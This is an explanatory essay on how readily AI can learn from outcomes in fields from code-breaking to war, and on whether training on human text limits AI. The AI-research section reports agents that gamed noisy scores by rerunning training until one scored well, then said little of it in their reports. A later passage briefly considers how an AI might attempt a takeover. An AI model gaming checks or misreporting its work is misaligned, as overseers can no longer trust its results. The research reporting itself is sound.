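Mathematics is unusually easy for AI to learn by trial and error, because a program can check a formal proof and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Governments and companies also care about code-breaking, weapons, medicine, research and politics. Feedback on whether an attempt worked arrives within seconds in some of these fields and may never arrive in others.

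### What learning from outcomes requires

A system that learns from outcomes needs a clear measure of success to identify which attempts to repeat. It also needs quick and cheap trials, because RL often takes millions of them. If real trials are slow or dangerous, a simulator can replace them, but only if what works in the simulator also works in the world. Finally, failures during training must be tolerable. The losses in AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games hurt nobody, but a surgeon or a general can't learn from millions of failures because people would die.

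"Human data" can mean records of human behaviour or measurements of the world that people collect. A model that perfectly predicts doctors' diagnoses will repeat the doctors' mistakes. A model that learns to predict biopsy results could outperform every doctor, because what people expected to find did not affect what the tissue contained. Both models can be trained in the same way, with the same loss function. Measurements do not limit a model to human performance, but human choices can still distort them. Doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they already suspect of having a disease, so the results provide little information about the patients they overlooked.

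The table rates how well a system can learn from outcomes in each field, not how good AI already is in that field.

| Field | Measure of success | Time per trial | Simulator or substitute | Harm from failed trials | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Whether the attack works | Seconds to days | Weakened versions of the scheme | None | Strong |
| Software | Tests, speed | Seconds to hours | The program itself | Low before release | Strong |
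| Drone racing, air combat | Winning the race or fight | Seconds | Good for flight, worse for enemies | None in simulation | Strong |
| Weather | What the weather did | Seconds on past records | Decades of measurements | None | Strong |
| Forecasting world events | Whether the event happened | Weeks to years | Past questions | Low | Partial |
| Medicine | Later tests, recovery | Days to years | Past cases | Injured patients | Partial |
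| AI research | Benchmark scores or expert opinion | Minutes to months | Smaller models | Mostly wasted computing | Strong to weak |
| Persuasion, negotiation | Changed opinions, value of the deal | Minutes to years | Models of people | Misled people, lost deals | Partial |
| Politics, military strategy | Often disputed, even afterwards | Months to decades | War games | Possibly catastrophic | Weak |

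### Code-breaking and software

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, each of which doubles an attacker's work, so halving the bits cuts the work to about its square root. Nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems.

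The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computation. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the people involved mostly managed the project and checked computations, and supplied no cryptographic expertise.

Code-breaking suits AI learning without human data because a researcher can create any number of keys, shrink a scheme until an attack finishes quickly, and see whether the attack succeeds. Larger versions may still take too much computation to attack, so researchers usually have to assess the full scheme's strength through mathematical analysis.

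The result does not establish that Claude is better than the best cryptographers in general. People had broken earlier candidates in the same competition, one of them in about an hour on a laptop. Anthropic also released an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, judges the two results very different in quality. Claude was also trained on human text first, so the attack shows what a model that already knows the literature can do when its answers can be checked reliably, not what a model could learn without that literature.

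Software offers similar feedback, since a computer can run a program and measure its speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts the figure at about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. This measures how much of a programmer's work a model can take over, but not whether the model does it better than the best programmers.

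AI has beaten the best human work in some narrower tests. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that rewrote a piece of code used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The new version improved on the best human versions by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task said the AI's strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, "but executed better".

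The same post describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One human contributor's new training algorithm cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Only four of the recent improvements listed AI systems as contributors. With a clear score to improve, AI had refined known methods beyond the best human results, but in this contest people had made the deepest changes.

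### Drones and fighter aircraft

Drone racers steer small aircraft through a series of gates at high speed. Researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel used RL in a simulator to train a program called Swift to race, with no recordings of human pilots. Swift earned reward for getting closer to the next gate and keeping it in view. Training took 100 million simulated steps and about 50 minutes on one computer. Real drones behaved a little differently from simulated ones, so the researchers recorded a few real flights, added the differences to the simulator and trained Swift further.

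Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time, its team reported in 2023. A fair coin would land heads at least 15 times in 25 flips about 21% of the time, so the number of wins is weak evidence by itself. But Swift lost only two of the ten races by flying more slowly than the human; the other eight losses involved collisions. In 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former league champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi.

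Swift also had weaknesses that its simulator helps explain. It had never trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often keep flying after hitting a gate. A change in lighting could also disrupt its vision.

Simulated air combat produced a more lopsided result. In a 2020 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program by the company Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. However, the program always knew its opponent's exact position, which no real aircraft does, and it relied on head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. In 2023, programs flew a modified F-16 against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, but DARPA did not say who won.

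The physics of flight is the easy part of modern air combat to simulate. The outcome also depends on the range of the enemy's missiles, the quality of its radar and the habits of its pilots, all of which the enemy tries to hide. A program that trains on wrong guesses about these will learn to beat an opponent unlike the real one.

### Weather

AI can learn to forecast the weather without a simulator because past weather provides the right answers. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on a reconstruction of past weather and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. This is ordinary supervised prediction, the same kind of training that produces a human-like chess player, but the model imitates the atmosphere instead of people, so a perfect imitation would produce perfect forecasts.

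The US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts are a demanding comparison because they come from human experts who consult many computer models. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that, through 6 September of the 2026 season, DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and had about matched them on storm strength. These results cover only part of one season, and a few unusual storms could change them. But the news agency AFP reported in November that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

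A forecaster also has an advantage over a fighter pilot or a doctor because its predictions don't change the weather, so it can learn from a fixed record without acting. But that record has few of the most extreme storms, and a warming climate may produce conditions it doesn't contain.

### Predicting world events

Forecasters of elections, wars and prices also find out what happened, but slowly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

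$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what later happened. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
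| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to tell whether the bots or the professionals were better. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the spring score a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to +2.37, so the bots may have caught up by then. Still, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the summer, so the bots had not met Cunningham's strong standard. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging helped less when most of the added forecasters were weak.

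In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that AI was probably level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI that follows market prices will overreact whenever the market does. It also says models have not equalled its forecasters in client work, though it calls the sample small. If a bot relies on market prices, part of its accuracy comes from the human traders who set them.

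The results of single events are also noisy. Suppose certain events happen 60% of the time, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 70%. The better forecaster would need about 370 resolved questions before the expected lead was twice its standard error. Developers can speed this up with old questions, but only if the model has not already read about the events. Questions about the next decade give almost no feedback in time to be useful.

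### Medicine

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a test of MAI-DxO, a system that organises AI models into a panel of simulated doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

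Park (2026), in the Korean article *의사보다 낫네*, adds that the 304 hard cases all came from the New England Journal of Medicine and that physicians without references got 22% right. These physicians were generalists, but hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or a team. The test therefore shows a large lead over the average doctor but does not show whether the system beats the best ones. It was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has begun a study with a Boston hospital to test the system on real patients.

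Feedback on diagnoses is better than feedback on treatments, because a later test often reveals what the patient had. A treatment record shows what happened after one drug but not what would have happened after another. Doctors also tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a good drug can look harmful in the records. Randomised trials solve this problem, but they can take years. MAI-DxO makes diagnoses, so it is better evidence that a system can combine existing medical knowledge well than that it can discover new treatments from outcomes.

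### Three tests of AI as an AI researcher

Experiments on AI research seem to contradict one another. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had beaten experienced human researchers at fixing faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw the model's scores on several benchmarks.

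For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten faults, spending up to eight hours on each proposal. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The winning methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

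But the people never got to test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, random variation would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. The agents also began with a survey of human research and mostly stayed close to it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published approach.

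Two months later, AI did much worse in an experiment by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training method, and the researchers compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after a correction for slowing training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Newer models that had probably read the human paper did better but still fell short of the human method, so having the right idea was not enough.

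Both experiments used a numerical score, but they compared agents with very different human work. Chen and colleagues' agents competed with untested proposals. Epoch AI's agents competed with a method that its inventors had been able to test and refine, and that had worked well enough to publish. Epoch AI's agents also had to improve on a strong existing method, while the small models in Chen and colleagues' experiment had faults that half an hour of training could reduce. It would be fairer to give people and agents the same problem, computing budget and chance to revise.

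In both experiments, some agents took advantage of random variation in scores. Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well, and their reports made little or no mention of this. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these involved repeating runs in this way. A score that varies by chance is an imperfect check, because an agent that can repeat a run many times will eventually get a good score from a useless method.

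The third test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. There was no outcome to measure, so it took the judgments of experienced researchers as the right answers. Fable 5, the best model, agreed with those judgments on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of several models, so its small lead over guessing is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

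If the researchers missed the value of a proposal, a model that preferred it would be marked wrong under their answer key, just as a model would be for identifying a dog that the labellers of a photograph had missed. Checking whether the model or the researchers were right would require carrying out both proposals, which could take months per pair.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that the models' unusual choices are not hidden insights. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers in the same four areas went on to study. The models were closer to people in their research directions than in their concrete approaches. In a blind review by experts, the AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. The experts could have missed a good idea too, but their review is better evidence than the models' disagreement with people alone.

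AI has sped up research despite its poor research judgment. METR investigated work at Anthropic and estimated that AI capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's own contribution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. People can choose the directions while AI does the programming and runs the experiments. When an experiment takes half an hour, agents can try a hundred ideas without being good at predicting which will work, but judgment matters more when each trial takes months of computing.

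### People as the environment

Persuasion succeeds by changing another person's mind, which researchers can at least measure by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where their persuasiveness differed. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. The same year, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers than people who were paid for success.

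The human persuaders in these experiments were ordinary online participants, so neither result says much about experienced campaigners or negotiators.

In a much larger experiment, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system can learn persuasion from its effects. They had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and used the measured changes in opinion to train a reward model. They then had a language model write several replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, as one would expect when the reward depends only on changing people's opinions.

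Listeners' reactions are human data, but like the raters' choices between summaries, they don't obviously limit a model to the level of the people who produce the speeches or texts. They measure how an argument affects people, so they can show that it works even if no campaigner has tried it.

An AI learning to persuade people would struggle to get enough reactions. If it learned from its mistakes by talking to a million voters, it would affect real opinions, and secret trials cause outrage. In 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its users, and decided not to publish the results after the users objected. Whether or not they should, companies with very popular chatbots could run far larger trials.

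A developer could have the program practise on simulated people instead. But we have no rules for human behaviour as exact as the rules of Go, so the simulator would have to learn from records of what people said and did. It would be least reliable for new arguments, which a superhuman persuader would most need to test. RL would also favour any argument that worked only because of the simulator's mistakes. Occasional trials with real people could correct those mistakes, as real flights corrected Swift's simulator, but what convinces people also changes, especially once they notice that a machine is trying to persuade them.

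Negotiation has a clearer score: the value of the deal. In 2025, researchers at MIT ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents reached agreement more often. But success against other AIs may not carry over to people. Similarly, the Diplomacy agent DORA did well among its own copies but badly among agents that had learned from human games. A business partner's trust or resentment may also matter for years after the deal.

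In politics and war, people disagree even about what counts as success. Historians still argue about whether particular wars were worth fighting, and nobody can rerun a war with a different strategy. War games allow many trials, but their designers have to assume how leaders and populations would react. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and in nearly all of them at least one model used a nuclear weapon. There is no record of real nuclear wars to show whether those choices were realistic or who would have gained from them.

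### Which advantages would bring power

Several fields with strong feedback are important in competition between states. A government with superhuman code-breaking could read its rivals' messages, and one with superhuman drones could win battles with fewer soldiers. Neither would need a better grand strategy than its opponents to gain these advantages. The same abilities also help defenders. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, before anyone depended on it. How much an attacker gains depends on whether the defenders find the weakness first and can replace the system in time.

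Holding power over people also involves judging whom to trust, keeping allies and anticipating opponents who adapt. Feedback on these skills is much weaker. An AI system trying to take control of a country could practise breaking into computers millions of times, but it could not practise the whole takeover, and a failed attempt would probably lead people to shut it down. It would have to rely on what it had learned from human history and on reasoning about a situation nobody had faced.

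Weak feedback also holds back generals and politicians, who learn from a small number of cases with unclear lessons. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, simple extrapolations from past trends gave better forecasts than the experts did. A model might surpass the best human strategists without learning from outcomes, because the best are not very good. But it would be hard to establish this before relying on the model's advice, and a persuasive model might convince leaders that it was skilled when it was not.

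AI research could change some of these ratings. Better AI researchers might build more accurate simulators of aircraft, cells or markets, and so turn slow fields into faster ones. They would find it much harder to get more feedback on how to win a war between nuclear powers, because each trial would be a war that everyone is trying to avoid.

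## Does starting from human culture hold AI near the human frontier or carry it further?

AI systems can learn little from outcomes in politics and war, so in those fields they have to rely mostly on what people have written. Even the models that proved famous theorems in 2026 probably began by imitating human text. Researchers disagree about the effect of starting this way. Some think it keeps AI close to what people already know, while others think it makes further progress possible. A few think it is a detour from a better way of learning.

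### A technology for passing on knowledge

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, so a buyer can use it without understanding how the product is made. A language model condenses a huge body of text and can also rearrange it, for example by putting ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly getting help from thousands of earlier applicants.

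On this view, people have to make the discoveries. They act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have these abilities, but do not expect larger models of the current design to acquire them. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote that paper, describes language models as less like minds than like "a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) still call it a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making.

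Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, had tested part of this idea with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in 2023. They asked people and models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is the most similar to a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. On problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, and GPT-4 about 76%. The other models did worse. The children's lead was small even then, and it is poor evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

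Farrell and colleagues think large models might find patterns in human knowledge that no individual can see, and suggest having models with different perspectives debate one another. Such patterns could advance the human frontier even though every piece of them came from people.

Their argument is weakest on reinforcement learning. In March 2025, they said that models that learn from text and human ratings have no conception of truth and falsity. A proof checker, however, gives a model information about truth that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The 2026 proofs are therefore strong evidence against the claim that large models can only transmit and reorganise what people know, but they don't show whether pretraining alone has that limit.

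### A head start on the search

Starting from human culture may carry AI further because it makes a model more likely to reach a first reward. Suppose only one sequence of 20 tokens solves a problem, and a model can choose from 50,000 tokens at each step. Random choice would find the sequence about once in $10^{94}$ attempts. A pretrained model that gets each token right half the time would find it about once in a million, the same odds as for the 20-step proof in the earlier example. Practice on easier problems could improve those odds.

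On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out, but he said that does not mean using them was a dead end for civilisation. He also called imitation "just short horizon RL", with episodes one token long.

The comparison is close to exact. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to the token a person wrote. If the model draws a token at random and earns 1 for matching the person, its expected reward is $p$, and RL changes the weights in the direction $\nabla p$, the one that raises $p$ fastest. Imitation lowers $-\log p$, which changes them in the direction

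$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

Imitation and RL with a reward for matching a person's token have gradients in the same direction, but the imitation gradient is divided by $p$, the probability the model gives that token. When $p$ is 0.001, the imitation gradient is a thousand times larger. An RL learner has to sample the token before it can learn anything, whereas an imitator sees it at once. Imitation therefore helps most when the model knows little. But the reward in this comparison is for matching a person, so another reward has to replace it for the model to surpass people.

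### A detour from experience

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Richard Sutton argued that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said they have no goal in the world, so in ordinary use they get no feedback on whether they were right. Sutton accepted that a system could in principle start from human knowledge and then learn from experience, but said that researchers who try this tend to get locked into relying on human knowledge.

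Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls language models both a good and a bad example of the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but the supply of human text eventually limits them.

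Many developers hope to get around this limit with synthetic data, which computers generate. Sutton thinks this is "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Someone would have to know what good training data looked like to generate it for the drone, so human expertise would remain the bottleneck. The drone wouldn't need that expertise if it learned from its own flights.

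The interviewers objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers have to keep finding and fixing the differences between the simulator and the road, and that a learner should build and correct its own simulator. His reply rests on what he and Sutton call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. Any learner's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which the learner has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

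The claim about synthetic data does not fit checked mathematics well. AlphaGeometry learned from computer-generated theorems, and no expert had to pick out the good ones. But people had to write down the rules of geometry, and Sutton and Javed are mostly concerned with parts of the world that have no such rules.

Javed and Sutton would both let machines learn from human culture. Javed expects it to be part of a system's experience, and Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Their main complaint is that developers freeze a language model's weights before people use it. If developers kept training the model on each new example, it would lose much of what it knew. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that a new example changes only a few weights much, and continually adding new random units that the network can use to form new concepts. If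 this worked at scale, it would answer Steven Byrnes's argument that a frozen model can't keep learning, while still letting the model start from human text.

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is taking a more radical approach. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin of Sequoia, one of its investors, describes the company as building a "superlearner" that will discover everything, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience, with no pretraining and no imitation. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round, and confirmed the six hires in September. It chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).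 None of this news shows whether the method works.

Three of the six worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which failed without human games, at least in short training runs. That failure shows how hard the bet is. Ineffable's learner will also train in what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach it". Someone has to build that world, so Sutton and Javed's objection to simulators may apply to Silver's company too.

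### Does progress slow near the best humans?

If human culture is a cap, systems that start from it should improve quickly until they catch up with people, then slow down. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at an MIT research centre, presents data up to 2023 on how long AI took to reach human level on benchmarks. AI took until 2015 to reach it on those released in 1998, and progressively less time on later ones. This shows that systems are catching up faster, but is little evidence of what happens afterwards. Many benchmarks compare models with ordinary people, and a test scored against human answers can't give a model credit for a better answer than the one in the key.

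Mathematics is a better test because it has no such limit. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024. They reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Progress didn't visibly slow near the level of the best students or professionals. By then, however, companies had added reinforcement learning to imitation, so this is evidence against a cap on the whole training process but doesn't show whether imitation alone has one.

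Forecasting world events may turn out differently. AI bots have caught up with Metaculus's professional forecasters but have not clearly passed them. If the gap stays near zero for several more seasons, that would be consistent with a cap near human level, but also with professionals already being close to the best anyone can do at predicting events that depend partly on chance.

### Keeping human ideas and leaving them

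AlphaGo learned from human games but also found the unconventional Move 37. AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play. Because a system can find good human ideas on its own, its resemblance to people is poor evidence that it is limited to those ideas.

Language models give more reason for concern. Farrell and colleagues expect them to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, and warn that this could make culture more uniform. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. The AI agents that fixed faults in small language models also tended to stay close to published methods.

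A model with uniform habits can still occasionally depart from them, particularly when it makes thousands of attempts and a checker keeps the ones that work. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a construction that was new to a leading specialist. Outside mathematics, the examples are less striking. Hassabis reports that a Google system called AI co-scientist analysed decades of literature and quickly reached a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance, but a team at Imperial College London had already spent years developing and testing the same one.

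### Systems that never learned from people

No system trained without human data has become general in the way language models are. AlphaZero used one algorithm for three games, but trained a separate network for each. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their algorithm Dreamer did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, though it also needed a separate network for each task. Dreamer learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. It learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without watching any human play, although the researchers rewarded it for milestones along the way, such as making a pickaxe.

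DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) came closer to being a single flexible learner. After training on a vast range of computer-generated tasks in simulated 3D rooms, it could work out a new task in a few minutes, about as quickly as people do. But all the tasks involved moving around and combining simple objects, so the training could not have taught it medicine or law.

The IBTimes UK article *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had found for itself, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of computer terminal tasks. The benchmark covers only one kind of work, so the result is not much evidence of general ability.

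The lack of a general system that learned from scratch is only limited evidence for starting from human culture. Companies have spent far more on language models than on learning from scratch, so the two approaches have not been tested equally. Much of what people mean by "general" also comes from human culture. A system that had never read anything could be excellent at controlling machines and still fail tests of law or history.

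### Can AI accumulate a culture of its own?

The definition of cumulative culture does not require the learners to be human. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that general AI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model can. They point out that earlier major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were also social. This is an argument from analogy, but a few experiments bear on it.

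In 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained generations of RL agents on simple memory and navigation tasks. Each new agent could watch one from the previous generation during part of its training, but eventually had to act alone. When training balanced copying with independent exploration, later generations outperformed earlier ones. They also outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

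Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tried something similar with language models the same year. Agents took turns deciding how much to give to another agent, who received double the amount. After each generation, the most successful half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. The Claude agents accumulated a useful norm, but not a new one, since people have long understood the value of such cooperation.

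Copying without any check can make a culture decay. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. Rare material tends to disappear first because a sample can miss it by chance. Suppose an unusual idea appears in one of 1,000 texts, and each new model is trained on 1,000 texts that the previous one produced. If each model reproduces ideas in the same proportions as its training texts, the idea has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation and about an 84% chance within ten.

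Now suppose a check favours the idea because it is good, so that each copy leaves an average of two copies in the next generation while the idea is rare. Its chance of ever dying out falls to about 20%. Keeping the original texts in the training data also helps. Other researchers found in 2024 that models did not collapse in this way when each generation's output was added to the human data instead of replacing it.

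AlphaEvolve already works as a small culture with a good way to check new work. It keeps a collection of its best programs and builds new ones from them. Hassabis singles out its discovery of a new way to multiply matrices, an operation central to nearly all neural networks. According to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the family of language models AlphaEvolve relies on, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. In formal mathematics, each theorem that a checker accepts can be used in later proofs, whether a person or a machine proved it.

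In most of these loops, people still choose the problems and decide which results go into the next model. But their share of the work is shrinking in AI research. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

### What people learn from superhuman programs

People also learn from machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice of move. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier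 new moves.

According to an essay on the study by the writer Henrik Karlsson, about 40% of the players' improvement came from moves they could have memorised from the programs, and the rest came from moves where they departed from the programs' choices. The players seem to have learned something about Go that they could apply for themselves.

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such ideas deliberately. They searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that did not appear in human games, and kept only those that helped a weaker program choose better moves. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. But each round had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle, and no comparison group practised without seeing the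 solutions. The study is therefore better evidence that people can learn a superhuman program's concepts than it is of how much those concepts help.

The best humans now learn from AI, so they are no longer a fixed standard for judging whether AI surpasses us. Professionals who study with a Go program are stronger than those who played before 2016, though still far weaker than the program. Their games and commentaries also become part of human culture, so a later model trained only on human text can learn ideas that a machine found first.

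### Inventing a game as deep as Go

Hassabis holds that to be truly creative, an AI would have to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, which is a higher standard than playing a move like Move 37.

In 2007, Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented games by combining rules from existing board games, having computers play the results, and scoring each game on qualities such as how uncertain the outcome remained. Its best-known invention is Yavalath, in which a player wins by making a line of four stones but loses by making a line of three first. A publisher sold the game and some people enjoy it, but nobody devotes their life to it.

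Some of Hassabis's standard is measurable. Researchers could have a program like AlphaZero teach itself a new game and count the levels of skill it passes through, where a player at each level beats one at the level below about three times in four. Elegance is partly about how short the rules are. But a game becomes worthy of study partly because people choose to study it, and people have studied Go for more than two thousand years. No single person is known to have invented it. Almost no human meets this standard either, so it is a useful description of great creativity but a poor test of whether AI has surpassed the best humans.

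In mathematics, the nearest equivalent is asking a question that opens up a new field. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI systems can do this. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

### Two forecasts

Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. Much of the progress in AI has come from persistence and from connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and models are already very good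 at both.

Patel (2026) does not think current models can do every office job, and says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that their lack of basic learning abilities limits their usefulness at work. The forecast depends on near-future AI researchers, human or AI, removing such limits.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10% to 20%. In this scenario, AI keeps improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of such a singularity above 50%.

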